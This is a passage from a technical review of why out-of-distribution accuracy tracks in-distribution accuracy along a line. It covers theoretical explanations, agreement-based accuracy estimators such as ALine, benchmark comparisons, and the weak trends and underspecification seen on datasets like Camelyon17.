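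The argument is simplest when ζ is zero, so that each model gets right everything that weaker models get right. Take three such models with ID accuracies a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ a₃. Let p₂₃ be the share of images that only the two stronger models get right, and p₃ the share that only the strongest gets right. Then

a₂ − a₁ = p₂₃ and a₃ − a₂ = p₃

On the shifted data these shares become q₂₃ and q₃. If the models keep their order, these are the gaps between their OOD accuracies. The three points lie on a line exactly when q₂₃/p₂₃ = q₃/p₃, meaning the shift multiplies both shares by the same factor. A change in the share of images that all three models get right, or all get wrong, moves the three points up or down together, so accuracy can drop a lot while the points stay on a line.

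The proof therefore needs a second condition, which limits how unevenly the shift can change these shares. Three models have eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers, and Mania and Sra restrict the six in which the models differ. If a pattern has probability P on ID data and Q on shifted data, they require

(1 − δ₁)P − ν₁ ≤ Q ≤ (1 + δ₂)P + ν₂

Under both conditions, the middle model's vertical distance from the line through the other two is at most

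(δ₁ + δ₂)(a₃ − a₂)(a₂ − a₁)/(a₃ − a₁)

plus small terms that depend on ν₁ and ν₂. To measure the constants for ImageNetV2, they checked all 274,560 patterns formed by triples of the 66 models. Every pattern fits with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008.

Their examples show that neither condition is enough alone. All three rows below start from ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%.

| Models | Size of shift | OOD accuracies (%) | Middle model's distance from the line (points) |
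|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly ordered | Unrestricted | 50, 90, 90 | 20 |
| Independent mistakes | As measured for ImageNetV2 | 64.6, 57.3, 82.6 | 16.3 |
| Perfectly ordered | As measured for ImageNetV2 | Any the conditions allow | At most 5.5 |

Real models are only approximately ordered. With ζ = 0.05, a numerical search found that the middle model could be up to 8.4 points from the line through the other two. Moving the line halfway toward the middle point reduces the largest distance from the line to 4.2 points. With tighter constants that cover 95% of the patterns, that distance is about 2.3 points.

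These guarantees are much looser than the trend. On probit axes, the farthest of the 66 models from the ImageNetV2 line is only 1 point away. Over the models' range of ID accuracies, 21% to 83%, the general guarantee is only that some line comes within about 11 points of every model, even if the models are perfectly ordered. The guarantee is weaker still for the CIFAR-10 replication, where some rare patterns became far more common, although the trend there is just as tight. The theory explains why similar models can't scatter freely, but not why they fit a line so precisely.

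The explanation also gives no firm reason for using the probit scale. Mania and Sra found that the lowest OOD accuracies possible under their conditions nearly follow the probit curve, and they suggest that the good fit may be a coincidence. Two straight line segments fitted to the raw percentages do almost as well, with an R² of 0.997 compared with 0.998 for the probit fit.

The similarity condition does help explain how a model can leave the line. Making ResNet-152 guess at random half the time, as described earlier, lowers its ImageNet accuracy from 78.3% to about 39%. AlexNet has 56.5% accuracy, so the original ResNet-152 must be right and AlexNet wrong on at least 21.8% of all images. The altered network still gets half of these right. It therefore correctly classifies at least 10.9% of all images that the stronger AlexNet gets wrong, a larger share than for any pair in the testbed.

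Mania and Sra guess that CLIP also differs from earlier models, which would allow it to be above the line. Andreassen and colleagues found that a pretrained model got some pictures right that every standard model got wrong. This gives the idea some support, but those pictures make up only about 0.5% of the test set.

A developer can't use the theory to predict whether a new shift will produce a line. Checking the second condition requires labels for the shifted data, and anyone with those labels can plot the accuracies directly. Mania and Sra also leave open whether models are similar because of their training data, their designs or something else. Nearest neighbors and random forests lie on the same CIFAR-10 lines as neural networks, so a shared architecture is unlikely to be the whole reason.

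### Random features

A different line of theory calculates the exact error of a particular learning method. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, study models that predict a number instead of a class. The inputs are Gaussian, and the correct output is a linear function of them. The shift, known as covariate shift, changes the covariance of the inputs but not the rule that links them to outputs.

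Ordinary linear regression shows the basic idea. With n input dimensions and m training examples, where m is greater than n + 1, the expected squared error is

error = noise variance × n/(m − n − 1) × average of rᵢ/λᵢ

Here λᵢ and rᵢ are the variances of the training and test inputs along direction i. On ID data every ratio rᵢ/λᵢ is 1. Suppose the shift changes the variance from 1.5 to 0.5 in half of the directions and from 0.5 to 1.5 in the other half. The average ratio is then (1/3 + 3)/2, or about 1.67. The shifted error is about 1.67 times the ID error however many examples the model trains on, so adding data moves the model along a straight line.

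The main result concerns random-feature models, which are neural networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the output layer. Tripuraneni and colleagues let the numbers of examples, input dimensions and hidden features grow in proportion. When there are more features than examples and no penalty on the weights, their formulas for both errors have the form

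error = A + B/(k − 1)

where k is the number of features per training example. The shift changes A and B but leaves k alone. Eliminating k therefore gives an exact straight line between the ID and OOD errors as the network gets wider. Unlike the line in Theorem 1, this one can have an intercept.

If the shift keeps the overall scale of the inputs the same, the theory also predicts a slope of at least 1 for a "hard" shift, which moves variance toward directions that varied little in training, and at most 1 for an "easy" one. Tripuraneni and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet, where the slope was above 1 for greyscale images and below 1 for the images that workers picked most often. This supports the theory only weakly, because slopes computed from raw percentages also depend on how close the accuracies are to 100%, as in the CIFAR-10 replication.

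The relationship becomes strongly curved, rather than exactly linear, when there are fewer features than examples. A small ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, bends the line only slightly. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to disagreement between models.

The result fits the finding in *CNS-Bench* that larger vision transformers did no better under shift than their ID accuracy predicted. But the result covers networks that differ only in width, so it doesn't explain why random forests and deep networks share a line. It also concerns squared error on ordinary axes, not accuracy on probit axes. And in the limit that Tripuraneni and colleagues study, random-feature models can learn only linear functions, whereas image classifiers depend on features they learn from the data.

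### Theory from 2025 and 2026

*Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) extends the theory with formulas for linear models during training by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps. The shift changes only the part of the calculation that concerns test error. These formulas could help explain why models stay on the line throughout training, which a theory of network width can't explain.

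*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general theory of deep learning, stresses that a model can perform well on new data only if the training and deployment environments are related in some way. Each explanation above assumes such a relation, but only part of it is easy to check. For example, a developer can measure the covariance of new images without labels, but needs labels to find out whether the rule linking images to classes has changed.

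The Gaussian explanation also depends on summarizing each classifier by one signal-to-noise ratio. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses a Gaussian model in which the data fall into subgroups with different means. A linear classifier's accuracy then depends on a weighted sum of terms, one per subgroup, each with its own signal-to-noise ratio.

With several ratios, equal ID accuracy no longer guarantees equal OOD accuracy. Suppose 90% of the ID data belongs to a common subgroup and 10% to a rare one. A classifier with 92% accuracy on the common subgroup and 74% on the rare one has 90.2% ID accuracy, and so does a classifier with 97% and 29%. If the shift makes the subgroups equally common, the first classifier's OOD accuracy is 83% and the second's is 63%.

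## Agreement between models and accuracy estimates without labels

Fitting a trend line requires labels for the shifted data, and anyone with enough of them can measure OOD accuracy directly. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line from unlabeled data by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer.

### Agreement on the line

The agreement between two models h and h′ is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer:

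Agr(h, h′) = P(h(x) = h′(x))

If two networks classify 1,000 satellite images and give the same answer on 830 of them, their agreement is 83%, whether or not those answers are correct. A pair of models can be plotted as a point, with ID agreement on the horizontal axis and OOD agreement on the vertical.

Baek and colleagues made such plots, on probit axes, for hundreds of neural networks and more than 20 shifts. They reported three properties:

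1. When OOD accuracy is strongly linear in ID accuracy (R² of at least 0.95), OOD agreement is also strongly linear in ID agreement.
2. In these cases, the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept.
3. When the accuracy trend is weak (R² of 0.75 or less), the agreement trend is weak too.

Together, these properties are called agreement on the line. Baek and colleagues chose the two cutoffs only to divide the eight shifts in the table into strong and weak cases. Across a larger set of shifts, the two lines gradually moved closer together as R² rose.

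| Shifted data | Accuracy slope | Accuracy intercept | Accuracy R² | Agreement slope | Agreement intercept | Agreement R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | −0.216 | 0.999 | 0.857 | −0.205 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839 | −0.226 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972 | −0.274 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | −0.228 | 0.995 | 0.870 | −0.239 | 0.996 |
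| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 | −0.289 | 0.974 | 0.766 | −0.266 | 0.974 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 0.952 | −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954 | −0.121 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides from a new hospital) | 0.373 | 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381 | 0.075 | 0.226 |
| iWildCam (new camera locations) | 0.700 | −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411 | −0.094 | 0.424 |

Neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line closely on Camelyon17 and iWildCam. Both do on the other six shifts, but on CIFAR-10.2 their slopes differ by more than chance would explain. The researchers drew 1,000 random sets of ten models and subtracted the agreement slope from the accuracy slope in each set. For CIFAR-10.2, 95% of the differences were between −0.120 and −0.030. For the other five shifts, the 95% range included zero, but these ranges are wide (−0.072 to 0.061 for ImageNetV2), so the test could miss a modest difference in slope. It also did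 not cover intercepts.

At 90% ID accuracy, the agreement line is higher than the accuracy line on all six shifts, by about 1 point on four of them, 2 points on ImageNetV2 and 4.5 points on CIFAR-10.2. Estimates that use the agreement line in place of the accuracy line should therefore be slightly too high for accurate models.

### Why accuracy on the line isn't enough

Two models agree when they are both right or when they make the same mistake. Their accuracies don't determine how often either happens. Suppose both have 80% ID accuracy and 60% OOD accuracy. If they always make identical mistakes, their agreement is 100% on both test sets and doesn't reflect the drop in accuracy. If they never make a mistake on the same input, their agreement falls from 60% to 20%. Both cases are compatible with the same accuracy line. For the agreement line to match it, the models' mistakes have to diverge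 on the shifted data by a particular amount.

High accuracy doesn't explain the match either. A model's agreement with a perfect classifier equals its accuracy, so agreement and accuracy would nearly coincide if all the models tested were almost perfect. But Baek and colleagues found that pairs of weak models were also on the line.

*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) had earlier found a more direct link between agreement and accuracy. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same data with different random seeds, disagreed on roughly as many test inputs as each got wrong. This is surprising because two networks with a 10% error rate could disagree on 0% to 20% of inputs. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate,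 or 0.9 to 1 times when the two networks were trained on separate halves of the data.

Jiang and colleagues explain this by calibration. If the network is trained many times, the share of runs that choose a class can be treated as the probability of that class. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, classes given a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. For pictures that 70% of runs call a cat and 30% call a dog, two random runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. If the probabilities are calibrated, 70% of these pictures are cats and 30% are dogs, so a random run is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 42%. The same calculation works for any split, so the average disagreement equals the average error.

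The proof also applies to shifted data, as long as the probabilities are still calibrated there. Jiang and colleagues tested this on PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. With pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an error estimate is most needed. Checking calibration on a new dataset also requires labels, so a user can't easily tell whether the condition holds.

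Agreement on the line doesn't require agreement to equal accuracy. It covers pairs of networks with different designs, and pairs of snapshots from a single training run, for which the calibration argument gives no guarantee. For most pairs in the CIFAR-10 testbed, agreement and accuracy in fact differed. If both follow the same probit line, the differences are related by

OOD gap = slope × ID gap

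where the gap is the average of the two models' probit accuracies minus the probit of their agreement. A pair whose agreement matches its accuracy on familiar data should therefore match on shifted data as well, and any mismatch should carry over in proportion.

*ODP-Bench* also provides some direct evidence that calibration isn't essential. It tested the agreement method on ImageNet-R and on RxRx1, a set of cell images from different experimental batches. Calibration was much worse on RxRx1, yet the method ranked models slightly better there, with a rank correlation of 0.979 compared with 0.926 on ImageNet-R.

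### Other kinds of model

Nearest neighbors, random forests and linear models share an accuracy line with neural networks on several CIFAR-10 shifts, but their agreement behaves differently. Baek and colleagues compared pairs of models within each family on foggy CIFAR-10 images. Agreement was linear for several families, but only neural networks had an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. Results were similar on CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, although random-feature models came close to a match on CIFAR-10.2. The researchers did not explain the difference.

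Later experiments suggest that whether the agreement and accuracy lines match depends mainly on how differently the models behave on unfamiliar data. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on the features of a fixed CLIP network. The lines matched when each classifier started from different random weights, so the match doesn't require training a whole neural network for each model.

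This may partly explain the earlier failures. Logistic regression with a fixed penalty has a single best solution, so two copies trained to completion on the same pixels end up nearly identical. They would agree on almost every example, familiar or shifted, so their agreement would not fall when accuracy did. Training the copies briefly from different starting points leaves more variation between them.

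### A theory of disagreement

Lee and colleagues studied when disagreement should follow a line in random-feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed. Tripuraneni and colleagues had analyzed the same kind of model. These models predict a number, so disagreement here means the average squared difference between two models' predictions. The two models can differ in their hidden weights, their training examples or both.

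As before, let k be the number of hidden features per training example. When k is above 1 and the weights are not penalized, the error has the form A + B/(k − 1), and the disagreement formulas that Lee and colleagues derive simplify as follows.

| What the two models share | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Training examples only | B′/(k − 1) |
| Nothing | A′ + B′/(k − 1) |
| Hidden weights only | A′ + B′/(k − 1) − C/(k − c) |

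The shift changes A′, B′ and C but not k or c (a number between 0 and 1). If the models share only their training examples, or share nothing, k enters the formula in one place, and eliminating it gives an exact linear relation between ID and OOD disagreement as the networks get wider. If the models share their hidden weights, k enters in two different ways and the relation is generally curved. So even in this simple setting, whether disagreement follows a line depends on what makes the models differ.

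Lee and colleagues prove that where the disagreement line exists, it has the same slope as the error line. The intercepts can differ. For example, as networks trained on the same examples get wider, they approach the same function, so their disagreement goes to zero on both distributions. Their error does not, because they all learned from the same limited and noisy data. The disagreement line therefore passes through the origin, while the error line generally doesn't. Using the disagreement line as the error line would give the right slope but the wrong intercept.

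A ridge penalty turns the exact line into an approximate one. Experiments on corrupted CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet images and on Camelyon17 generally agreed with the theory, although real images violate its assumptions. The theory helps explain the matching slopes that Baek and colleagues observed, but not the nearly matching intercepts. It also concerns squared error instead of accuracy on probit axes.

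### Estimating accuracy with ALine-S

Baek and colleagues used the pattern to develop two methods for estimating OOD accuracy. Both need several models, labeled ID data and unlabeled OOD data. The simpler one, ALine-S, has four steps.

1. Measure each model's accuracy on the labeled ID data.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair of models on the ID data and on the OOD data.
3. Convert the agreements to probits and fit a line that predicts OOD agreement from ID agreement.
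4. Apply that line to the probit of each model's ID accuracy, then convert the result back to a percentage.

For ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. If a model has 76% accuracy on ImageNet, the probit of its accuracy is 0.706. The line gives 0.972 × 0.706 − 0.274 = 0.412, so the predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 is Φ(0.412), or about 66%. The accuracy line, which requires labels to fit, gives 64%. For a model with 85% accuracy on ImageNet, the two lines give 77% and 75%. These two-point differences are close to the method's average error on this shift, 2.08 points.

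Fitting the agreement line also provides a check on the estimates. If the points are widely scattered, property 3 suggests that accuracy isn't linear either, so neither the estimates nor the ID ranking is reliable. Most other methods of estimating accuracy without labels don't provide this check.

### The equations behind ALine-D

ALine-S uses a model's disagreements with others only to help fit the shared line. ALine-D also uses them to estimate that model's own accuracy. Suppose that accuracy and agreement follow the same line. For two models with ID accuracies a₁ and a₂ and unknown OOD accuracies b₁ and b₂, subtracting the equation for their agreement from the average of the equations for their accuracies gives

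½[Φ⁻¹(b₁) + Φ⁻¹(b₂)] = Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + slope × {½[Φ⁻¹(a₁) + Φ⁻¹(a₂)] − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement)}

The intercept cancels out, and everything on the right can be measured without OOD labels. Suppose two ImageNet models have ID accuracies of 76% and 85% and agree on 80% of the ID images and 71% of the OOD images. With a slope of 0.972, the right side is 0.553 + 0.972 × (0.871 − 0.842), or about 0.58, which is the average of the two models' OOD probits.

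One pair of models gives one equation with two unknowns, the models' OOD probits, so it can't determine either one. Adding a third model gives three equations with three unknowns. If the averages for the three pairs are m₁₂, m₁₃ and m₂₃, the first model's OOD probit is m₁₂ + m₁₃ − m₂₃. For example, averages of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 give probits of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, which correspond to OOD accuracies of about 73%, 58% and 66%. With more than three models, there are more equations than unknowns. Ten models have 45 pairs, so ALine-D uses least squares to find the ten probits that best fit all 45 equations.

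Three models are the minimum for a unique solution, but a larger set may give a better estimate of the slope. On ImageNetV2, the average error of the accuracy estimates was about 2.5 points with very few models and fell as the set grew. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, it was below 1.8 points even with very few models, and adding more didn't reduce it. Sets of models with varied designs gave better estimates than sets with a single design on CIFAR-10.1 and the foggy images, but worse ones on FMoW.

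The models can all come from one training run. Baek and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 every five passes through CIFAR-10 and used the saved versions as the set. ALine-D estimated their accuracies on CIFAR-10.1 with an average error of 2.2 points. With a ResNet-50 and ImageNetV2, the average error was 3.6 points. Someone with only one network to evaluate can use saved versions of it instead of training dozens of others.

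### Errors compared with other methods

The usual alternatives rely on a model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) scores how certain each prediction is and sets a threshold so that the share of ID predictions above it equals the model's ID accuracy. The share of OOD predictions above the same threshold is the estimate of OOD accuracy. Difference of confidences (DOC) takes the model's ID accuracy and subtracts the fall in its average confidence from ID to OOD data. A third alternative, direct agreement, treats the OOD agreement of two models as their average accuracy, similar to the approach of Jiang and colleagues.

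The table gives the average absolute error of each estimate, in percentage points, from the tests by Baek and colleagues.

| Shifted data | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | DOC | Direct agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 3.87 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 7.64 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 11.50 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 3.93 | 3.47 |
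| CIFAR-10 with snow | 1.32 | 1.97 | 1.31 | 5.49 | 2.57 |
| FMoW | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 8.99 |
| RxRx1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 0.75 | 8.69 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 13.57 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 5.02 | 7.35 |

Where agreement is linear, ALine-D's estimates are usually within about two points of the true OOD accuracy. CIFAR-10.2 is the exception, as the mismatched slopes would suggest. ATC is nearly as good on most of these shifts and better on ImageNetV2. Its main weakness is that it estimates OOD accuracy poorly for inaccurate models, while ALine does about equally well for strong and weak ones.

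On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where agreement isn't linear, ALine-D is off by about five points. It still does better than the other methods in the table, except on iWildCam, where averaging the models' confidence had a slightly lower error of 4.46 points. Baek and colleagues don't know why ALine-D works this well when its main assumption fails. One possible reason is that it uses each model's own disagreements, which still carry some information when there is no common line.

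The approach also extends beyond classification. Baek and colleagues applied it to 99 question-answering systems trained on Wikipedia passages and tested on Amazon reviews. They measured agreement by scoring one system's answers as if the other's were correct. Agreement on the reviews rose linearly with agreement on Wikipedia passages (R² = 0.94), and ALine-D estimated the systems' scores on the reviews with an average error of 2.8 points.

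### Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model

Most networks in the original experiments had trained for many passes through the data. A developer today is more likely to take a foundation model, a large pretrained model meant for many tasks, and fine-tune it briefly. Several copies made this way may behave almost identically. Saxena and colleagues point out that agreement must fall along with accuracy under the shift for the estimate to work, but copies that make the same mistakes on unfamiliar data will keep agreeing.

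They compared three ways of making the copies differ: starting the last layer (the head) from different random weights, shuffling the order of the training data, and training each copy on a different random 10% of the data. They changed one of these at a time and also varied the length of training, to get copies with a range of accuracies.

For linear classifiers on CLIP features, accuracy and agreement were both strongly linear on most shifts with all three methods, but the two lines matched only with random heads. With the other two methods, the agreement line was close to the diagonal, as if the shift did little harm.

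The table shows the resulting errors of ALine-D as a percentage of the true score, so an estimate of 55% for a model with 50% accuracy has an error of 10%. The CIFAR-10 column is for CLIP, and the others are for fully fine-tuned language models. The language models answered questions about Amazon reviews and Reddit posts or, in SNLI, judged how two sentences are logically related.

| What differed between copies | CIFAR-10 with corruptions | Amazon | Reddit | SNLI |
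|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the head | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of the training data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Subset of the training data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Random heads gave the lowest error in every column. They kept this advantage when the researchers trained all the copies on equal amounts of data, so it did not come from training on more data than the 10% subsets. The advantage was smaller for fully fine-tuned models than for linear classifiers, and it disappeared for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch for up to 200 passes, where any source of variation was enough. Longer training seems to give copies more opportunity to diverge.

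The rule has exceptions. For language models that write out an answer instead of marking a span of text, all three sources of variation produced matching lines. For linear classifiers on the features of GPT-2, an early language model, training on different subsets gave a slightly lower error on SNLI than random heads (5.3% versus 5.9%). Saxena and colleagues have no theory of why random heads usually work best.

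They also combined fine-tuned versions of 11 language models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families. The models shared one accuracy line, and their agreement followed it, even though they had learned from different collections of text, which can put image models on different lines. ALine-D's error on the Amazon questions was 3.6%, compared with 24.4% for ATC. Confidence methods are at a disadvantage on this task because a system has to choose both the start and the end of the answer. ATC did better on ImageNetV2 with CLIP-based classifiers, where its error was 3.0%, compared with 8.4% for ALine-D.

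Fine-tuning seems necessary. Saved versions of the language model OLMo 7B showed no strong linear trend in either accuracy or agreement when tested zero-shot. For CLIP, however, a little training was enough. Linear classifiers with random starting weights had matching lines after training on only ten pictures per class.

### Newer benchmarks

ODP-Bench provides the broadest comparison, with 29 shifted datasets, 1,444 models and ten estimation methods. It counts a method as effective on a dataset if its estimates have a rank correlation above 0.7 with the models' true accuracies. The agreement method was effective on 20 datasets, more than any other method, and ATC was effective on 19.

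| Shifted data | Rank correlation, agreement method | Rank correlation, ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| ObjectNet | 0.973 | 0.794 |
| FMoW | 0.859 | 0.964 |
| iWildCam | 0.508 | 0.669 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.197 | 0.503 |
| CelebA (hair color in photographs of faces) | 0.162 | 0.392 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | −0.530 | 0.052 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.637 | 0.296 |

High values in this table show that ID accuracy predicts the order of the models, but not that the estimated percentages are right. Whenever its slope is positive, ALine-S applies one increasing function to every model's ID accuracy, so it gives the same ranking as ID accuracy, which can be used without measuring agreement. The negative correlation on Camelyon17 is compatible with the five-point average error that Baek and colleagues found there, because estimates can be close on average and still put the models in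 the wrong order.

The agreement method did poorly on all three datasets where the test set was a subgroup that models handle badly. In CelebA, for example, most training photographs of blond people show women, and the test photographs show blond men. ODP-Bench attributes the failures to spurious features, such as this link between hair color and gender. To check that small subgroups weren't themselves the problem, it also tests each class of PACS separately, and there the method's rank correlation was between 0.68 and 0.92.

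Some newer methods work with a single model. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses the raw class scores that a network produces before converting them to probabilities. It learns from labeled ID data which regions of these scores tend to go with correct answers, then estimates the chance that each OOD prediction is correct. The main version's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.2 points on CIFAR-10.1, 4.2 on CIFAR-10.2 and 3.2 on ImageNetV2.

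Those errors are similar to ALine-D's, but Liu and colleagues did not include ALine in their comparison, and they used different models. The choice of models matters a lot. A version of DOC was off by 2.7 points on ImageNetV2 in the tests by Liu and colleagues and by 11.5 points in those by Baek and colleagues. These two sets of results therefore don't show whether ALSA or ALine is more accurate.

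### When agreement is linear but the estimate is wrong

Baek and colleagues recommend using the agreement line to check whether accuracy is on the line. The check worked on the shifts they tested, but it can't guarantee the result, because agreement doesn't depend on the correct labels. Suppose that in a two-class task the new images look just like the old ones, but a new labeling rule reverses 20% of the labels at random. A model with 90% ID accuracy then has 74% OOD accuracy. The models' answers haven't changed, so their agreement hasn't either, and every pair of models lies exactly on the diagonal. The fit would be perfect, and ALine-S would give an estimate of 90%. If the new rule instead reversed only the labels that strong models get right and weak models get wrong, the weak models would become the more accurate ones, and agreement still wouldn't change.

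The labeling rule doesn't have to change for this to happen. If every model has learned to associate blond hair with women, they may all answer "not blond" for nearly every blond man. Two models that each give that answer for 95% of these photographs agree on at least 90% of them, although each is right on only 5%. In any task with two classes, a pair of models that are almost always right can have the same agreement as a pair that are almost always wrong. Agreement can therefore follow a linear trend even when all the models share an error.

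The CLIP classifiers that differed only in the order of their training data are a milder example from a real experiment. Their accuracy and agreement were both strongly linear on most of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, so they would have passed the check, but the accuracy estimates were off by 37% on average. Varying the starting weights reduces this risk but can't remove errors from the pretrained features or the training data.

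It is also unclear how straight the agreement line has to be. Saxena and colleagues excluded shifts with an agreement R² of 0.95 or less from their main comparison and reported them separately, although many people would consider some of those R² values high.

| Shifted data | R² of agreement | ALine-D error (% of true score) | ATC error (% of true score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 with glass blur | 0.93 | 66.0 | 25.5 |
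| CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.85 | 65.6 | 42.8 |
| ImageNet with glass blur | 0.87 | 74.2 | 16.0 |
| iWildCam | 0.85 | 22.1 | 37.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.59 | 10.1 | 6.5 |

These percentages are relative to true accuracy, so the same error in points gives a larger percentage when accuracy is low. Even so, R² is a poor guide to the size of the error here, since Camelyon17 has by far the weakest agreement trend but the smallest error.

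Saxena and colleagues advise against using agreement as the only signal of OOD performance. A small labeled sample is an obvious addition. With 200 labeled examples, the margin of error for a model with 66% accuracy is about 7 points. A sample of that size is too small to improve on ALine's estimates where the method works, but large enough to reveal its failure on blond men.

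## Real datasets where the trend is weak, curved or reversed

Camelyon17 is a well-studied exception to accuracy on the line, since neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line there. The dataset consists of small patches from scanned lymph-node slides of breast cancer patients, and a model must decide whether each patch contains tumor tissue. The OOD patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so similar tissue can look different on the new slides.

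Miller and colleagues trained 461 models on Camelyon17. Among those with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. A hospital that knew only a model's ID accuracy therefore couldn't tell whether it would work on OOD data.

### Looking for the cause of the scatter

Miller and colleagues changed how they trained the models and checked whether the points moved closer to a line. They also averaged accuracy over ten runs with different random seeds, which should remove most of the effect of random variation in training.

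| Training | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, until training converged | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| From scratch, stopped early using ID validation data | – | 0.77 |
| From scratch, stopped early using separate OOD validation data | – | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With random color changes to the training patches | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging barely changed R² for ordinary training, so random seeds alone can't explain the scatter. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't help either. Randomly changing colors to imitate the differences between hospitals raised average OOD accuracy and made the trend much tighter. This suggests that much of the scatter comes from how models respond to unfamiliar staining. However, all the models trained this way had fairly high ID accuracy, so the tight fit might not extend to weaker ones. Early stopping on ID data also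 helped, but Miller and colleagues could not explain why.

Another possible cause is that many test patches are nearly the same. The dataset has thousands of patches but only 50 slides, ten of them from the OOD hospital. A model that handles the staining of one slide badly may get most of that slide's patches wrong, so the test is less precise than it would be with the same number of independent patches.

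To see whether near-duplicate test images could produce scatter, the team ran a simulation with airplanes and cats from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. They took a few images of each class and made altered copies until each test set had 10,000 images. R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as the number of original images per class grew from a handful to hundreds. Repetition in the training data lowered R² much less. With only two original training images per class, R² was still 0.89. The simulation shows that near-duplicate test images can hide a trend, but it doesn't show that they do so on Camelyon17.

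Near-duplicates can also make the ID test too easy. Wildlife cameras take photos in bursts, and the first version of iWildCam randomly split photos from the same cameras between the training and ID test sets, so a test photo could show the same animal in the same place as a training photo. On this version, fine-tuned models formed a nearly vertical line because their ID scores were all high but their scores at new cameras varied widely. The later version splits the photos by date and produces the rising trend described earlier. Some training settings also changed between the two experiments, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the new split is the main reason for the difference.

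### Underspecification

This kind of vertical spread is usually called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good ID performance. Those models can still differ in OOD accuracy.

They compare the problem to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, suppose a tumor detector computes the score

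score = w₁ × (cell shape) + w₂ × (stain color)

and the two features always have equal values in the training hospital. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 then gives the same scores on ID data, so the data provide no reason to prefer one pair to another. If stain color means nothing at the new hospital, the model with w₂ = 0 will work there and the model with w₂ = 1 will fail.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between ID accuracy and good behavior in use. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they consider cancerous. The ink may reflect information that isn't otherwise visible in the photograph, so the most accurate model on such photographs has to use it, and will do worse on photographs without ink. Every well-trained model should share this defect, whereas in an underspecified problem some models with top ID accuracy may have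 no defect.

One way to tell the two apart is to train a model several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, and test the copies on shifted data. If they all lose about the same amount of accuracy, a conflict is the more likely explanation. If their results diverge, the procedure is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues found this divergence in image classification, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

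On a plot of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, underspecification spreads models vertically, so a developer can raise OOD accuracy without losing ID accuracy. A conflict instead produces an inverse trend, in which higher OOD accuracy comes with lower ID accuracy.

### Four patterns in 172 pairs of datasets

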